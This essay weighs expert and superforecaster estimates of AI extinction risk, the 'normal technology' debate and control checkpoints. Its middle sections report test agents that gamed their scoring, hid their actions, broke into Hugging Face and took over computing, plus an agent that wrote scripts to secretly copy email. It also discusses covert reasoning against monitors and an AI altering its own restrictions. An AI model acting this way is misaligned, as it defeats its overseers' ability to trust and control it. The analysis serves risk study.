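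When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 about AI's effect on society by 2040, the panel expected a larger effect than it had in summer 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also covers the arrival of AGI, under a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters' date is slightly earlier, whereas in 2022 superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts, though that was a different panel answering a different question.

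### From missed progress to missed danger

A critic can use these results to argue as follows:

1. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.
2. A more capable AI is more dangerous.
3. So forecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction.

The conclusion might be true, but the forecasters' answers limit how far the first premise supports it. Superforecasters who put the risk at 0.225% said they would put it at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Someone who shared their other beliefs and became certain of AGI by then should therefore put the risk at about 1%, half the experts' estimate without that assumption. The sceptics in the 2023 project would change their estimate even less. They already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Raising this to 100% would raise their risk estimate from 0.12% to at most about 0.13%, if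 the date of arrival made no difference.

The critic has a better argument about timing. If fast progress makes AI the main force in the world this century instead of in 2450, some of the 30% probability that sceptics spread over a thousand years belongs before 2100. But test scores alone don't show that AI will become the main force that soon. The participants had said in 2023, before most of the surprising results, that progress in many AI abilities would not change their estimates much. They were waiting for evidence about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

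Short-run accuracy was not correlated with long-run forecasts, and the superforecasters made a large error on AI, the technology in question. Both facts count against inferring from the superforecasters' record that their 0.38% estimate is reliable, as people who prefer the low estimates may be equally tempted to do.

No one has scored any of the forecasts for 2050 or 2100, and humanity's survival to those dates would barely distinguish the superforecasters' extinction forecasts from the experts'. Survival to 2030 would favour the superforecasters' figure for that year by a factor of 1.0002. Survival to 2100 would favour their 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. A disaster caused by AI that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100 would be far more informative, favouring the experts' 12% over the superforecasters' 2.13% by a factor of 5.6.

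## Applying the method to AI

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer, caused several real incidents. These incidents provided some of the evidence that the sceptics in the 2023 project were waiting for.

People who think AI differs from earlier technologies usually name one or more of four properties. AI can pursue a goal through a long task without step-by-step instructions, copy itself, help develop its successors, and work competently in many fields. A property is relevant if it weakens one of the protections that earlier technologies had: local effects, dependence on operators, and time to react.

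### Pursuing goals over long tasks

AI agents and autopilots both pursue goals without step-by-step instruction, but an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, while an autopilot uses methods its designers chose. Agents can read email, browse the web, write code and operate other software with little human involvement, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. An operator who doesn't direct each action has fewer chances to notice a bad one, so this property reduces both the agent's dependence on operators and the time people have to react. The agent still needs people to supply its electricity and hardware.

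The best-documented evidence is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were effectively impossible to complete as intended. It expected each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, but the agents communicated and divided up the work. Some tried to interfere with how OpenAI scored them, and others looked for ways to hide what they were doing. Many reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

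Hundreds of agents took part in the attack to find out how OpenAI was grading them, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. METR and Redwood Research investigated from outside OpenAI and published their review in August.

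This is a small failure of a kind people had predicted. Swoboda and colleagues describe the older argument, called *instrumental convergence*, that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. An agent could therefore do harm while pursuing an ordinary task, and in July many did. But they were pursuing a test score, which is very different from pursuing power over people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept the general argument but deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

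Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers mostly blamed the incident on the agents' goals, while security practitioners mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Both explanations can be right. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is weak evidence that nobody can control such agents, but good evidence that a leading company will run them without adequate controls.

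OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September and another on 18 November. In the November case, an agent wrote but never ran scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. In September, OpenAI also introduced a new system for disclosing such cases, so the growing list doesn't show that agents are getting worse. To measure a trend, we would need the number of incidents per hour of use, counted in the same way throughout.

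### Copying itself

Software that copies itself is not new. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes the worm that graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released on 2 November 1988. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Afterwards, the community set up an emergency response team.

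The Morris worm therefore belongs in the record, and people recovered from it. But the internet of 1988 served mostly universities and the military, so the worm's limited harm is weak evidence of what a similar failure would do now. The worm also had a fixed set of methods, so people could study a copy and block it. Azhar is concerned that an AI agent can search for new methods and combine them as it goes.

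An AI agent that could copy itself would remove the protection that comes from effects staying local. If it could also keep its copies running, it would depend less on its operators. Hardware makes this harder for AI than for a computer worm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note in *AI Survival Stories* that developers train large models on specialized chips that are scarce and extremely hard to make. Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, but a leading model still can't run on just any office computer.

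The July incident is poor evidence about self-copying. OpenAI was running the hundreds of agents, so their number doesn't show that they could multiply. Breaking into a company is also a different ability from keeping a copy running there after people try to remove it. The self-copying test used as a crux in the 2023 project covers both abilities. Success in a prepared test would be stronger evidence that an AI can copy itself than that its copies can survive, because nobody in a test is trying hard to remove them.

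### Helping to develop its successors

People have long used machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better computers. AI would be new in this respect if it could do the research itself, with people contributing less and less. Cappelen and colleagues explain the worry that once AI systems are about as capable as human researchers, each improvement will also speed up the next one. People could then lose the time to react that helps protect them from catastrophe.

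The time lost would depend on whether some part of the work can't be sped up. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months.

- If every improvement takes 12 months, ten of them take ten years.
- If each takes half as long as the one before, ten take just under two years, and so would any larger number.
- If 6 of the 12 months go on something AI can't speed up, such as building hardware, and only the other 6 halve each time, ten improvements take about six years.

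The second case is the explosion people fear. The third is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

There is still little direct evidence on how much of the research AI can do. An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, offers early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

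Two cases are not much evidence, and agents that can't do open-ended research may still speed it up. If they write the code for experiments, a company can run more experiments with the same staff. But if people still have to decide which results are good, AI can't yet speed up that part of the work. To find out whether the feared loop has begun, we should measure how quickly AI is improving, because AI can take on a much larger share of tasks without progress getting faster.

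### General competence

Electricity is also a general technology, but people have to build a separate device for each use. An AI model that can write, plan, program and analyse data could replace operators in many jobs at once. Sienicki and Sienicki add that if important institutions rely on the same model, their failures may become correlated. A fault that would have stayed within one company's software could then affect all of these institutions on the same day.

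The scores on exams and mathematics competitions show that AI is now capable in many subjects, but not that it is equally good at everything. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity, so the idea of a system that exceeds humans overall may make no sense. They answer that the danger doesn't require such a system. Millions of AIs at roughly human level could be dangerous because there are so many of them, if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy.

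Unevenness can also be a reason for concern. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they underplayed it and therefore underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. Someone who waits for AI to become generally competent before worrying could miss a danger that appears in one field first.

Most of the four properties have a precedent, but AI differs from the precedents in combining them. The Morris worm couldn't plan, for example, and an autopilot can't write software. The combination is a better argument for novelty than any single property, but a long enough list of features makes any technology unique, so the critic still has to explain what the combination does. The most plausible answer is that a system that can plan, copy itself and work in many fields could get around obstacles that stop a system with only one of those abilities. So far, the incidents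 provide evidence about planning and cooperation, but much less about the full combination.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known case for keeping AI in the same class as earlier technologies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species. Their later guide restates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

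1. A long chain of causes separates an increase in AI's abilities from its effects on society.
2. The benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.
3. So individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities to shape the effects.
4. Many limits on AI are outside the system, so even an AI that improves itself would not remove them.
5. So the speed at which AI's abilities grow matters less than how people deploy it.

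The first premise has some support from past forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which he has conceded. They also point out that the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections did not happen, while the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. These examples suggest that knowing what AI can do isn't enough to predict what it will do to society, but they give no reason to expect the surprises to be small.

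Adoption also looks familiar. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk to historians published by How to Think About Technology, describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on wide use. How quickly offices adopt chatbots has little bearing on what an agent might do inside the company that built it.

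Others argue from the history of regulation or of earlier fears. Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They find that new risks usually look more like old ones than people acknowledge, and that the remedies are closer at hand. They claim no expertise in AI, and they still expect governments and criminals to do serious damage with it.

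The best version of this case allows for powerful AI, but it requires people to remain in charge of the things a dangerous AI would need and to get enough warning from minor accidents to improve their controls.

### What its defenders changed after July

The Hugging Face incident contradicted the second premise, because the agents did their damage during a test, before OpenAI had deployed them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Damage before deployment also removes some of the opportunities on which the third premise relied, because customers, courts and regulators usually get involved only after a product is on sale.

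Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another of their claims, the *continuity hypothesis*. Rogue behaviour became obvious and was widely publicised while agents were still bad at concealing what they did and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small. If this pattern continues, people will learn to control AI from small failures, as they did with boilers. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough in it.

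The publicity is a point in favour of continuity, because it provided the kind of warning that a sudden catastrophe would not. But the claim that agents are bad at hiding their tracks can rest only on the agents that people caught, since an agent that hid successfully would not appear in any incident report. Many AI safety researchers also expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make small failures harder to notice just as agents became more dangerous.

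The two sides therefore disagree mainly about control. AI Futures Project rejects several claims in the normal-technology essay, including that AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems is sufficient even if their goals are wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan still think that an extra dollar spent on control does more good than one spent on alignment. The incidents can't settle this, since OpenAI had not used the available controls properly. A better test would be whether a company that uses those controls properly can keep its most capable agents within their limits, and then do the same with the next generation.

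Another critical essay, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that the original is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence against the argument. The accusation that people who warn of disaster enjoy the drama is equally irrelevant to whether they are right.

### Whether people could stop at a checkpoint

A separate argument for safety is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is simply "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the longer version, in which a dangerous AI must pass a series of checkpoints:

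- People decide whether to build a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off if it becomes a threat.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that only the first checkpoint is promising. They say a superintelligence could acquire resources and access by persuasion or hacking, and could prepare for attempts to switch it off. Their reasoning follows from their definition of superintelligence, so it is open to AgentMa's complaint that people treat enough intelligence as a solution to every obstacle. It also doesn't apply to systems that fall well short of that definition. The later checkpoints may work for those systems, and OpenAI eventually contained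 its agents in July.

The first checkpoint requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. New abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Since then, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have called for slower development. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the industry could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". These statements make an agreement more likely than it seemed in 2023, but companies still have an incentive to continue because one that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

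Swoboda and colleagues also examine the claim that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, so that fixing those failings would be enough. The July incident gives this claim some support. But they argue that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They add that leading experts disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt that people will identify the relevant failings in time.

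### From lost control to extinction

People use "loss of control" for very different events. A United Nations scientific panel on AI described it in September 2026 as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days and then stopped them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, calls this a significant loss of control and says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing. This loss was temporary, whereas the feared catastrophe requires people to lose control permanently.

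Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps that would have to follow and argue that each needs its own evidence. The table compares a slightly simplified version of their sequence with the July incident.

| Step towards extinction | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does something dangerous | Agents attacked a company although nobody had asked them to |
| It affects the real world | They broke into Hugging Face's systems |
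| The harm spreads on a large scale | It did not |
| People fail to stop it | OpenAI was slow to notice but contained the agents |
| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | It did not |
| People fail to survive or recover | They did not face this |

The incident confirms the first two steps and offers a little evidence about the fourth, but it provides no support for the last two. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone. An argument that everyone would die has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They also treat two other outcomes separately: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence for either outcome is not evidence that everyone would die. The loss of influence could happen gradually,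 without a disaster, as people delegate more and more decisions.

They describe the problem of control with a simple formula. If C_AI is the capability of AI systems and C_control is people's capacity to monitor and restrain them, the gap is

G = C_AI − C_control

The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the formula helps organise questions but can't calculate a risk. A widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing safeguards may have a margin to spare. A gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

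The usual theoretical argument for the last step starts from goals. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set it out without endorsing it:

1. Any attempt to specify human values completely will be imperfect.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Humans depend on that environment and would object to the disruption, so taken to an extreme it would kill them, either as a side effect or to prevent interference.
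4. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful AI, because the restrictions are themselves part of the world that it can change.

This argument explains why an AI might kill everyone without hating anyone, which is the part of the path that most people find strangest. But it is about an AI that pursues its goal with unlimited power, and Kovarik and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't estimate how much power would be enough. It therefore has the same gap as the lithium explanation of Castle Bravo, in which every step was possible but nobody had checked the quantities.

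Testing the hypothesis directly would be unacceptable unless people were already confident that it was false, and even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask what a theoretical model would need. It would have to represent humans as something the AI can affect, rather than just as a label, and allow for their extinction. It would also have to let the AI alter any restriction placed on it, yet be simple enough for experts to work out the AI's best strategy. Such a model may be extremely difficult to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real. This should equally trouble people who are sure of disaster and people who are sure of safety.

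### Two worked estimates

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to quantify the disagreement. They treat the four safeguards that Grossi varied (technical limits, a ban, harmless goals and human oversight) as layers of safety, and humanity survives if any one of them works.

Cappelen and colleagues think that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. How confident depends on what counts as significant. To bring the risk below 1% with four layers, each layer needs about a 68% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. To bring it below 0.1%, each needs about 82%. Neither figure is absurd for one layer, but either is hard to justify for all four, because one cause can defeat several layers. For instance, a company in a hurry might neglect both its AI's goals and its own monitoring.

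The estimates below adapt this model. Both cover the period to 2100 and leave out deliberate misuse by people. They combine the two ways of preventing powerful AI into one step. They also add a final step because catastrophe here means extinction, while Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive. Every input is an illustrative assumption. The last four inputs apply only if the record of past technologies does not apply to AI, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

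| Assumption | Sceptic | Worried reader | Sceptic's total if she adopts the worried reader's value | Worried reader's total if he adopts the sceptic's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record applies to AI despite its new properties | 80% | 10% | 0.20% | 4.5% |
| Risk of extinction if the record applies | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 19.9% |
| AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity | 70% | 90% | 0.13% | 15.4% |
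| Its goals conflict with human survival | 30% | 70% | 0.18% | 8.5% |
| People fail to detect and disable it | 20% | 70% | 0.23% | 5.7% |
| The loss of control leads to extinction | 5% | 50% | 0.50% | 2.0% |

For the sceptic, the risk if the record doesn't apply is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.21%. Her total risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.21%, or 0.12%. For the worried reader, the risk if the record doesn't apply is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 22%, and his total risk is 19.9%. These totals are close to the final medians of the two groups in the 2023 project, but those groups did not use these inputs.

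The last step accounts for more of the gap than any other input. If the worried reader changed only that value to the sceptic's 5%, his estimate would fall by nine tenths, to 2.0%. This result depends on how the two have split their estimates among the steps. Another sceptic might put the last step at 50% and the chance that people fail to stop a dangerous AI at 2%, and reach the same 0.12%. To change her mind, she would need evidence about control rather than about the last step.

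The shared value of 0.1% also has a large effect on the sceptic's estimate. Someone would arrive at roughly that value if, before looking at the record, they thought a typical invention carried a risk of 1 in 1,000. If both readers used Laplace's 0.98% instead, the sceptic's total would rise to 0.83%, while the worried reader's would hardly change. About two thirds of the sceptic's original estimate therefore comes from an opinion about technology in general.

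Neither reader should expect the July incident to end their dispute. Suppose neither has taken it into account yet, and both think such an incident was twice as likely if people will fail to stop a dangerous AI as if they will succeed. The sceptic's probability of failure then rises from 20% to 33%, and her total from 0.12% to 0.15%. The worried reader's probability of failure rises from 70% to 82%, and his total from 19.9% to 23.4%. Both have reason to be more worried, but they are about as far apart as before.

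An observation about the last step would do more to bring the sceptic and the worried reader closer to agreement. Swoboda and colleagues cite an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its energy and computer chips. As long as that need exists, it is a good reason for a low value, at least for an AI that plans ahead. People can check whether it still exists by tracking how much of the work of running power stations, making chips and repairing machines requires humans. If machines could do all of it, the sceptic would lose one of her main reasons for 5%. The worried reader would have a good reason to lower his 50% if the work still depended on people decades from now, even with very capable AI.
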